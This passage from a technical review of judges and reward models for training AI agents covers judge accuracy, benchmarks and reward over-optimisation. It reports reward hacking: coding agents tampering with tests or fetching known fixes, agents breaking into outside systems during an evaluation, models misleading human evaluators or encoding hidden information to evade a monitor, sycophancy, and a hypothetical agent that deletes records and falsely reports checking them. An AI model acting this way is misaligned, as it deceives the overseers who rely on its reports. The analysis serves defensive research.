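Yao and colleagues instead stop a coding agent after a fixed number of turns and have a judge predict from the unfinished work how well the attempt would have gone. The judge uses criteria that a stronger model wrote by comparing earlier attempts with known test results. Agents trained this way solved 51.6% of new problems, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts and real test results, and their training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That figure excludes the tokens used for the complete attempts that the stronger model compared to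 write the criteria.

The prediction was not very accurate. When two attempts had different test results, it agreed with the tests about which was better only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two rewards are not interchangeable, even though they led to similar agents. In the city's case, stopping at step 100 would shorten the record and still include step 60, but the record would show a clean table and no consequences. The judge would flag a problem only if its criteria already covered missing people.

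### Asking the right question about a step

Many of these methods need something to judge single steps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests when such judgements can be trusted. It studies decision models, which pick an option or return a score instead of writing text, and focuses on one called JEV. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

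JEV was a poor agent. It completed 70.8% of household tasks with two independent parts, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 14.7% of tasks in which one part had to come first, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. It tended to put the mug on the table without heating it, because it could do that in one action.

As a judge, JEV made the same mistake when it was given the record only up to the action being scored. In one attempt the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave the premature placement 0.79 out of 1 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it was given the whole attempt, the scores changed to 0.60 and 0.76. Hindsight improved the scores, but the premature placement was still rated above walking to the microwave, which scored 0.50.

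The question asked mattered as much as how much of the attempt was visible. When Liu and colleagues asked whether the task would succeed, the average score was 0.63 for actions that achieved part of the goal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. With the whole attempt visible, that question has the same answer at every step. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

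They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, adding half of each step's score, measured from the group average, to its GRPO advantage. The success rates on household tasks were:

| What the judge saw | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did the action help?" |
|---|---|---|
| The record up to the action | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The whole attempt | 69.3% | 82.9% |

GRPO alone reached 72.8%, so asking the wrong question about the whole attempt appears to be worse than having no step scores. On shopping tasks the same combination beat GRPO alone (68.3% against 56.8%), but asking whether the action helped was again best, at 71.4%. The GRPO figures come from another paper, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the four settings.

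This result is compatible with PRInTS, whose scorer did worst with the full record. That scorer read long web pages from earlier steps and never saw what came later, whereas these household attempts had at most 30 short actions. For 300 steps, it would make sense to give the judge a shortened record of what happened before and after the action, but nobody has tested this here.

Hindsight also helps only if the consequences are in the record. The later steps of the city's analysis show that the deletion led to a table without gaps and a report without errors, so a judge may well answer that the deletion helped. Zhang proves that a text log, the action and the reward can be identical in two worlds, one in which the action helped and one in which it did harm. To tell them apart, a developer can restore the exact state before the step and try something else. In the city's case, the developer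 could copy the machine as it was at step 59, continue once with the deletion and once without, and compare the 60% in one report with the 48% in the other. This comparison still measures only the step's effect on the reward, so if the judge prefers the report with the firm finding, the deletion will appear to have helped.

### Can the methods be ranked?

Four of the papers trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same two benchmarks. The table shows success rates.

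| Paper | Household: GRPO | Household: new method | Shopping: GRPO | Shopping: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 75.3% | 90.0% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 83.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 77.6% | 83.8% | 66.1% | 73.6% |

Every method beats its own baseline by at least six points, which is fairly strong evidence that finer credit helps on tasks of this size. But the baselines differ by up to 11 points, and plain GRPO in one paper does better at shopping than two of the new methods do in others, so the differences between methods could easily come from differences in set-up. In all four papers a program checks the final result, and the city has no such program.

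### How wrong credit shows

A rising success rate is weak evidence that a method credits the right steps, so developers have to examine the credit itself. The simplest check is to measure how much the credit varies between steps within an attempt. If useful actions score about the same as actions that changed nothing, or if most attempts show no variation at all, the method is in effect giving every step in an attempt the same score.

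Repetition is another sign that an agent is exploiting step rewards. An agent that is rewarded each time it takes the same kind of step will take that step more often, so attempts get longer and step rewards rise while the success rate does not change. Counting how often each criterion is rewarded within one attempt shows which criterion is responsible.

A judge can also blame the step where a mistake becomes visible instead of the step where the agent made it. In the city's case, a judge that notices the missing people may cite step 300, because the agent makes its claim in the report there. Training would then change the wording of the reports. A developer could catch this by counting deletions in each batch of attempts. If the reports become more cautious but the agent deletes records as often as before, the penalty is going to the wrong step.

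## Testing the judge before training on it

However a developer divides a judge's verdict among an agent's steps, the judge's mistakes spread across those steps too. Measuring those mistakes before training is easier than discovering them in the trained agent. The test should use attempts by the agent the developer is about to train, because a judge that catches one agent's failures may miss another's.

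### Collecting and labelling attempts

A basic test has four parts:

1. Run the current policy on tasks like those in training and pick attempts at random.
2. Have at least two people label each attempt as a success or a failure without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle disagreements by going back to the evidence.
3. Run the judge, and count the failures it passes separately from the successes it rejects.
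4. Repeat both counts for short and long attempts and for each type of task.

Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones, so a lenient judge will look less accurate on long attempts because more of them are failures. To find out whether length itself is the problem, the developer should compare the share of long failures that the judge passes with the share of short failures it passes.

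The sample also has to be large enough. If a judge passes none of n failures, its true error rate on failures could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 2%, a developer needs about 150 failures with no wrong passes. At ten hours of reading per attempt, labelling 150 of the city's 300-step analyses would take one person 1,500 hours. Planted failures take less time to label because the developer already knows the right verdict. They show whether the judge can catch the planted mistake, but not how often it misses mistakes the agent makes by itself.

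### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100. A judge passes 90 of the successes and 180 of the 900 failures, so its false positive rate (the share of failures it passes) is 20%. It gets 810 verdicts right, for an accuracy of 81%. But it passes 270 attempts in all, and only 90 of them, or one in three, are real successes. This share is the judge's precision:

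precision = successes passed / all attempts passed

Precision matters in training because the agent learns to repeat the attempts that pass. If the false positive rate were 2%, the judge would pass only 18 failures, and 90 of its 108 passes (83%) would be real successes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

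In the example, the judge passes 27% of attempts, and 10% actually succeed. If its verdicts were unrelated to the truth, they would be right 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.90 = 68.4% of the time. The judge is right 81% of the time, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684), or 0.40.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures | 81.0% | 33% | 0.40 |
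| Passes 90% of successes and 2% of failures | 97.2% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Rejects everything | 90.0% | undefined | 0 |

Rejecting everything gives a higher accuracy than the judge in the top row, although it would teach the agent nothing.

Precision and kappa both depend on how often the agent succeeds. If half of all attempts succeeded, the judge in the top row would have a precision of 82% and a kappa of 0.70 with the same error rates. So a false positive rate of 20% does the most damage early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Kappas from tests with different success rates aren't comparable.

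Rejected successes usually do less harm, since the agent only loses some good examples. But if a judge rejects every success of one kind, such as honest reports of no effect, the agent will learn to avoid them.

### Judging work on a screen

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. Earlier researchers had often reused trajectories from existing benchmarks, along with any ambiguous instructions and faulty labels. Sun and colleagues collected new trajectories on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, using agents from four model families. Three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each trajectory and labelled it a success or failure, with written reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the trajectories. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest and discarded trajectories with quality problems.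 The labelling took about 800 hours and left 440 successes and 579 failures, some of them 100 steps long.

The researchers also selected a hard set of 284 trajectories, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Many of the failed trajectories read like completed tasks. Every judge received the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last five screenshots, and had no tools for checking anything.

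The table shows the share of successes and the share of failures that some of the judges passed. The last column applies these judges' error rates on the full set to an agent that succeeds 10% of the time.

| Judge | Full set: successes passed | Full set: failures passed | Hard set: successes passed | Hard set: failures passed | Precision at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% | 48% |
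| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 90.7% | 54.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, just short of the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common requirement for training. In their data, 86% of the attempts it passed were real successes. If it judged an agent that succeeds one time in ten, more than half of the attempts it passed would be failures, so 90% accuracy is too low a bar for an agent that is still learning. GPT-5.2 was less accurate overall (83.9%), but slightly more of the attempts it passed for such an agent would be real successes, because it passed fewer failures.

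On the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as a judge would get by rejecting everything. Across all judges, Windows tasks were the hardest to judge and phone tasks the easiest.

About two-thirds of the wrong verdicts accepted an incomplete task, typically because the agent claimed to have finished it. Leaving out the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, whereas showing the judges different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The judges therefore needed the agent's own account, even though it also misled them. The city's confident report would mislead them in the same way.

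Individual verdicts were also unstable. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed, though overall accuracy stayed about the same. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because strong judges tended to fail on the same trajectories.

### OS-Shepherd

The most reliable judges are expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of smaller open judges with 9 and 35 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter judge would cost about $68 for the same run.

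OS-Shepherd's training labels came from several strong models that judged each trajectory, not from people. The researchers kept a trajectory only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and the strongest judges all agreed. OS-Shepherd first learned to imitate the judges' written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on failures that looked like successes.

The training mainly made the judge stricter. The 9-billion-parameter model passed 14.0% of failures on the full set, down from 40.1%, and 42.4% on the hard set, down from 85.9%. But it also rejected 13.4% of successes on the full set, up from 1.1%. On other researchers' benchmarks, it again caught more failures than the untrained model.

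These are good results for such a cheap judge, and the human labels in the test make them credible. But selecting by agreement can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

### Choosing the better of two attempts

Some reward models learn from comparisons, so developers also need to know whether a judge can pick the better of two trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs in which agents had the same task and tools. The tasks involve planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when the available tools don't help. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts, and the rest contain deliberate flaws. To make some of the flawed ones, a model edited the text of a high-scoring attempt, for example so that it ignored an updated request, but left the tool results unchanged.

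The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% over seven categories, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy varied widely between categories. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals (84.8%) but got only 45.8% on the harder planning tasks with several user turns. That planning category has just 73 pairs, so 45.8% is consistent with guessing. A developer who looked only at GPT-5's average of 68.5% would miss both results.

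Wang and colleagues report that several judges fell below chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. Long records are clearly harder to judge, but the evidence for a collapse is thin. No single trajectory in the benchmark is that long, so the finding applies only to judges that read two together. Few pairs can reach that length, and the paper doesn't give the number. When the researchers grouped trajectories by number of turns instead, general-purpose language models still averaged 65.8% on those with more than 30 turns, while reward models that score each trajectory separately averaged 52.0%.

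The wrong choices followed patterns that a developer can test for:

- Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly.
- After many helpful turns, they often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end.
- When a user changed the request midway, weak judges rewarded agents for completing the original plan.
- Judges gave credit for retrying a failed command even if the agent changed nothing.

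Language models supplied the benchmark's reference labels. Two people checked 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (kappas of 0.71 to 0.86), but those figures don't measure how often they agreed with the models' labels.

### Testing the labels

If the reference labels are wrong, a developer may reject a good judge or trust a bad one. One example is AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025), which Rosset and colleagues describe as 1,302 web trajectories from agents based on four language models, on tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled the trajectories, and the benchmark tests whether judges can identify success, side effects and repetitive loops. Its main result was that no judge's precision exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

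The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues then had another expert recheck 30 random trajectories that the original experts had labelled successes and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. However, the new expert considered 8 of the 30 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

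The 27% is the share of labelled successes that were wrong, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate. With only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%. The estimate also depends on one person applying Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success. Even so, a perfect judge tested against such labels would appear to wrongly reject about a quarter of successes.

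Careful procedures reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Senior reviewers in the OSReward project re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set and found that 18 had the wrong label.

Programs also make labelling mistakes, as Snowflake's audit of programming tests showed. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with the scripts in existing benchmarks on about a quarter of desktop tasks. They point out that such scripts are imperfect, so a judge's true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than its rate of agreement with the scripts.

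Human labels also become an unreliable test of a judge if people see its verdict before giving them. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.58 with outside annotators, but they had read its verdict and reasoning before giving those labels. Against the labels they gave before seeing its output, its kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successes. The annotators' first labels agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, so the claim that this judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other doesn't hold for independent labels.

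When the judge disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. One annotator said an agent's search for the cheapest used Porsche had looked right because it had set all the correct filters, but the judge flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. A fair way to settle such cases is to keep the original labels and give every disagreement to a third person, who sees both verdicts without knowing which came from the judge.

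### Why people agree less about process

The same annotators agreed less about how well the agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. Their kappa was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for a simple verdict on process. When they scored the process from 0 to 1 and the researchers counted 0.8 or more as good, kappa fell to 0.36.

People judge an outcome by comparing the end result with the request. Judging the process also requires them to decide what the agent could have known at each step, which alternatives were reasonable and how much to penalize each mistake. Two statisticians who know about the 300 missing people would probably both reject the city's report, but one might give the agent most of the credit for a careful analysis with one common shortcut, while the other might consider the shortcut inexcusable.

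Turning scores into verdicts makes the annotators' disagreement look worse. Their scores differed by 0.21 on average, but even scores of 0.79 and 0.81 give opposite verdicts. After the annotators read the judge's reasoning, the number of tasks on which they disagreed about process fell only from 29 to 28. Developers who test a process reward should compare scores rather than verdicts and collect more opinions on each attempt.

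Models also struggle to judge whether an agent stayed within what the user wanted. In OSReward, people gave each successful attempt one of two grades for this. The best model, GPT-5.5, correctly identified only 58.7% of the attempts with each grade, averaged across the two grades. Giving every attempt the same grade would score 50%.

### What a good score can't show

A judge's benchmark score gives some indication of its usefulness. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues had five judges each choose one of four attempts at each task. Choosing at random gave the agent a score of 49.3, and always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have given 61.5. The agent scored 55.1 with Qwen-Plus as the judge and 49.4 with Llama-3.2-8B, which had been close to guessing on Plan-RewardBench.

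But in that test, the agent had never trained against the judge. Training makes any rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that was rewarded by mistake. Suppose a judge passes 2% of failed attempts, and the ones it passes all end with a confident statement that the agent has checked its work. Those attempts receive the full reward, so the agent learns to write such statements. Once most of its failed attempts contain one, the judge will pass most of them, even though the judge hasn't changed.

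The hard set in OSReward gives an idea of how much a judge's error rate can change. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly passed 11.1% of failures in the full set and 30.3% in the hard set, although nobody had trained the agents being judged to fool it.

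## Training against the judge and detecting exploitation

When a developer trains an agent against a judge, the training algorithm searches for behaviour that the judge scores highly. Some of this behaviour is better work, and some only exploits the judge's mistakes. Over-optimisation means continuing this search after higher scores stop indicating better work.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

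The simplest search involves no training. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the judge. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how much this improves true quality in a simple model. P is the judge's score and G is the true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average attempt. If the two follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with correlation ρ, then

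G = ρ × P + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is random noise unrelated to the score. The judge chooses by P alone, so the noise in the chosen attempt still averages zero. This gives

average quality of the chosen attempt = ρ × average of the highest of N scores

A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, so selecting with an imperfect judge gains exactly ρ times as much as selecting with a perfect one. The highest of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge gains 1.54 and a judge with a ρ of 0.5 gains 0.77. The weaker judge would need nearly 600 attempts to gain 1.54. That is wasteful, but in this model choosing from more attempts never makes the chosen attempt worse.

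### Why true quality can fall

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents against learned reward models, and Gao and colleagues (2022) did the same with language models. In both cases, the learned reward could keep rising while true performance peaked and then fell.

The simple model can't produce a fall in quality because it assumes that average quality always rises linearly with the score. In practice, the highest scores may go to attempts that exploit a flaw in the judge. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 attempts at the city's question, the agent falsely states that it has checked the missing records. The judge gives these attempts its highest score, but their quality is two standard deviations below average. For all other attempts, the simple model holds with a ρ of 0.5. The table shows the average quality of the chosen attempt.

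| Attempts | Perfect judge, simple model | Judge with ρ = 0.5, simple model | The same judge with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.67 |

With 10 attempts, the chance that at least one contains the false statement is only 1%, so the judge's flaw hardly matters. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%, and the judge always picks an attempt with the false statement if there is one. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection because it also makes the rewarded statement more common in later attempts.

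Reddy M and Karmakar saw both patterns when they used learned judges to choose short computer programs. In a small test with six possible instructions, the true score of the chosen program peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. The score reached 0.83 when they chose programs by running them instead. In a larger test, scores levelled off without a clear fall under a weak judge and were still improving at 4,096 candidates under a stronger one. The risk of a fall therefore depends on the judge and the task, and the evidence doesn't show that every imperfect judge eventually causes one.

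This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because selecting for high judge scores can favour ordinary solutions that the judge overrates. The same researchers had a language model write 32 ordinary solutions to each of a set of programming problems. On 13% of the problems where the solutions varied in quality, the judge gave 0.8 or more to at least one solution whose true score was 0.2 or less.

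### Wrong answers that convince people

A reward model that learns from people's judgments can also learn the weaknesses in them, and an agent that exploits the reward model may then mislead people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model based either on human evaluations of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

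The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

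| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their code was harder to read, and it passed the evaluators' own tests even when it failed many of the benchmark's tests.

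This result is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering never received the passage. The code also shortened the passage given to the model being trained, leaving too little information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither model could identify the right answers, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments sounded.

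Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too.

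They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found milder problems, such as cut-off descriptions in roughly a third of cases. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about a well-built training run. It is still relevant to agents because a judge that reads only the city's report, like a reward model without the passage, lacks information it needs (partial observability), and this can happen without a programming error.

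There is also evidence from a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model answered that this was "incredibly powerful". Chandna and colleagues accept that misleading behaviour has arisen in real products, but attribute it to training on feedback from users, who have different incentives from paid annotators.

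### How coding agents exploit their rewards

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes what happened with four kinds of reward for coding agents. It argues that checking an agent's code is becoming harder than generating it, the opposite of Leike and colleagues' second assumption. The Qwen Team judges a reward signal by three qualities:

- Scalability: developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training.
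- Faithfulness: the signal reflects what the user really wants.
- Robustness: the signal stays accurate for unusual attempts and as the agent gets better at exploiting it.

According to the paper, most signals have only two of three qualities, which are scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit. Expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. The claim about expert review assumes the expert has enough time, since a ten-minute review may be neither faithful nor robust.

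| Task | Starting point | Problem | What the team adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a repository | Tests | Agents looked up the original fix or tampered with tests | Better-matched tests and a monitor of the agent's behaviour |
| Building web pages | A rubric applied to code and screenshots | Agents wrote longer and longer code to raise the score | A judge that sees recordings of the page in use |
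| Daily work for software engineers | Users' replies | The team expected agents to exploit a reward model based on them | Training directly on the replies |
| Building a program from a specification | An evaluator agent | The evaluator skipped tests or repaired the code it was judging | A stricter evaluator that selects training examples |

For bug fixing, the team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60.0% overall. They tampered with the evaluation software in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41.5% of those passed. Agents may tamper mainly when they are already failing, so these figures don't show how much tampering helps.

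For web pages, the new judge works in three stages. One model plans clicks and other actions, software carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. Agents trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code stayed about the same length. Extra code earns no points when most of the score comes from how the page behaves.

The engineers judged the coding assistant's work through their ordinary replies to it, without being asked for labels. A model classified each reply as approval, rejection or neither, which gave about 536,000 labels. Excluding the opening requests, only 3.5% were approvals and 20.0% were rejections. Training then made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. On an internal benchmark, this raised the success rate to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all the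 responses alike.

The paper calls user feedback relatively robust because users care whether the work is useful. That is reasonable for an engineer who runs the code the same day. It is much less convincing for the city, which would thank the agent for its firm finding and learn the truth a year later. The GPT-4o update also shows how badly user approval can mislead.

The fourth task is closest to the long work discussed here, but the evidence for it is the most limited. When choosing the best of up to four programs, the evaluator agreed with the tests 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after the team improved the evaluator's instructions. Adding more rules lowered agreement to 59.6%. The team used the evaluator to choose 9,139 attempts for a model to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number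 of randomly chosen attempts. These results don't show how accurate the evaluator would remain if an agent were trained to satisfy it.

Exploitation also distorts measurements of what agents can do. In June 2026, METR's estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Agents also sometimes act outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) raises the further concern that learning to exploit rewards can lead to misbehaviour outside the exploited tasks.

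### Fresh labels during training

Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which learned to play endless rallies, showed why labelling has to continue during training. Reddy M and Karmakar tested the same idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that wrote short Python programs. They trained it with GRPO for 400 steps in four ways. The first used a simple reward model that was trained on 1,600 tested programs and then frozen. In two others, they retrained the same reward model every 25 steps with new labels for 10% of the latest programs. The labels came from real tests in one case and from a language-model judge in the other. The fourth used the tests themselves as the reward.

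| Reward | Final reward | Final true score | Highest true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated with a model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The frozen reward model gave the highest rewards to the worst final programs, which had shrunk to about 17 tokens. Updating the reward model prevented most of this damage, and updates based on real test results worked better than those based on the judge's labels, which were wrong by 0.32 on average.

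The experiment had only one run per method, and the researchers chose a weak reward model so that over-optimisation would be easy to see. Even the run that used the tests as its reward ended well below its peak, so exploitation can't explain all of the decline in the other runs. But the frozen model's result was so much worse that updating probably does help.

The evidence is mixed on whether new labels should go to the attempts the judge chooses or to random ones. In the small program-selection test, 150 labels on the programs the judge had chosen were more useful than 1,500 on random programs, probably because the judge's choices include the programs it overrates. But when a single judge had to cover many different problems in real code, random labels did slightly better, and an even mixture did no better than labelling the judge's choices alone. The researchers don't know why, so developers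 should compare the two methods on their own tasks before using most of their labels on one.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent's behaviour moves away from that of the starting policy:

reward = judge's score − β × ln(current probability / starting probability)

Both probabilities are of the text the agent has just written, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over everything the agent writes is the KL divergence.

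Suppose training raises the agent's chance of writing the false statement about missing records from 1% to 50%. The natural logarithm of this 50-fold increase is 3.9, so with a β of 0.05, the penalty for the statement is about 0.2. If the statement raises the judge's score by 0.5, the agent still benefits from writing it. With a β of 0.2, the penalty is 0.78, which outweighs the higher score. But if the agent had started with a 1% chance of really checking the missing records, the larger penalty would discourage that improvement just as much.

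All four of Reddy M and Karmakar's runs had a small penalty of this kind. The run with the frozen reward model still failed, and its KL divergence reached 1.35, compared with 0.096 in the run whose reward model was updated with test results. Reddy M and Karmakar didn't test larger penalties. A penalty slows the agent's changes during training, which gives a developer more time to notice a problem, but it slows useful learning as well as exploitation.

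### Several judges

An attempt that fools one judge may not fool another, so a developer can use several judges and average their scores or, more cautiously, take the lowest. If three judges give the city's report 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, averaging still gives it a fairly high reward of 0.67, while taking the lowest gives it only 0.2.

Adding similar judges helps little, as Sun and colleagues found with majority voting. The Qwen Team had a model vote several times on the quality of the team's programming tasks. Increasing the number of votes from three to five made the model better at recognising whether the tests matched the instructions (from 75.0 to 78.4 on a combined measure of precision and coverage), but slightly worse at recognising clear instructions (from 93.8 to 93.2).

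Additional judges are more useful when they look at different evidence. For example, tests check the final code, while a behaviour monitor checks how the agent produced it. For the city, checking the row count and recalculating from the original data would help more than having two more models read the same report.

### Updating the judge along with the agent

A monitor with a fixed list of forbidden behaviour will miss whatever the agent learns next. For bug fixing, the Qwen Team therefore updated its monitor throughout training:

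1. The monitor goes through each attempt's commands, internet access, file changes and final code, looking for known shortcuts.
2. If it finds one, the agent's reward is reduced.
3. After each interval of training, a reviewer model reads a sample of attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
4. The team adds recurring new shortcuts to the list.

The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

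| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut found | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a shortcut found | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, even though more than 40% of that agent's successes involved shortcuts.

The results are impressive, but the same monitor both shaped the training and counted the shortcuts. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, it would appear in the first row as an honest success. People should therefore inspect a sample of the unflagged successes. A reviewer model also supplied the updates, so human judgement entered mainly through the original description of what counts as a shortcut.

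In another of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, the effect of updating a language-model judge depended on the method. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes increased its average error from 0.35 to 0.40. Training a small additional model to correct the judge's scores, using features of the code and real test results, reduced the error to 0.15. A simpler correction that only rescaled the scores also reduced the average error, but made the judge overrate the worst cases even more. Rescaling also can't change which attempt ranks first, so it can't displace one that got there by exploiting the judge.

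### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The methods so far depend on someone or something noticing the exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for exploits that nobody can recognise, provided they take more than one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. An early step can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to exploit. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

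r(t) + a(t)

The approval, a(t), is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model and can take as long as necessary, but must not base the estimate on what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval.

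The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower on average over ten runs, but the programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

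In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. Nationality affected repayment in the simulation, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training led the model to secretly encode nationality in the rewritten text, but MONA did not. The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera and be rewarded twice for one job. Ordinary training also led to this behaviour, and MONA prevented it.

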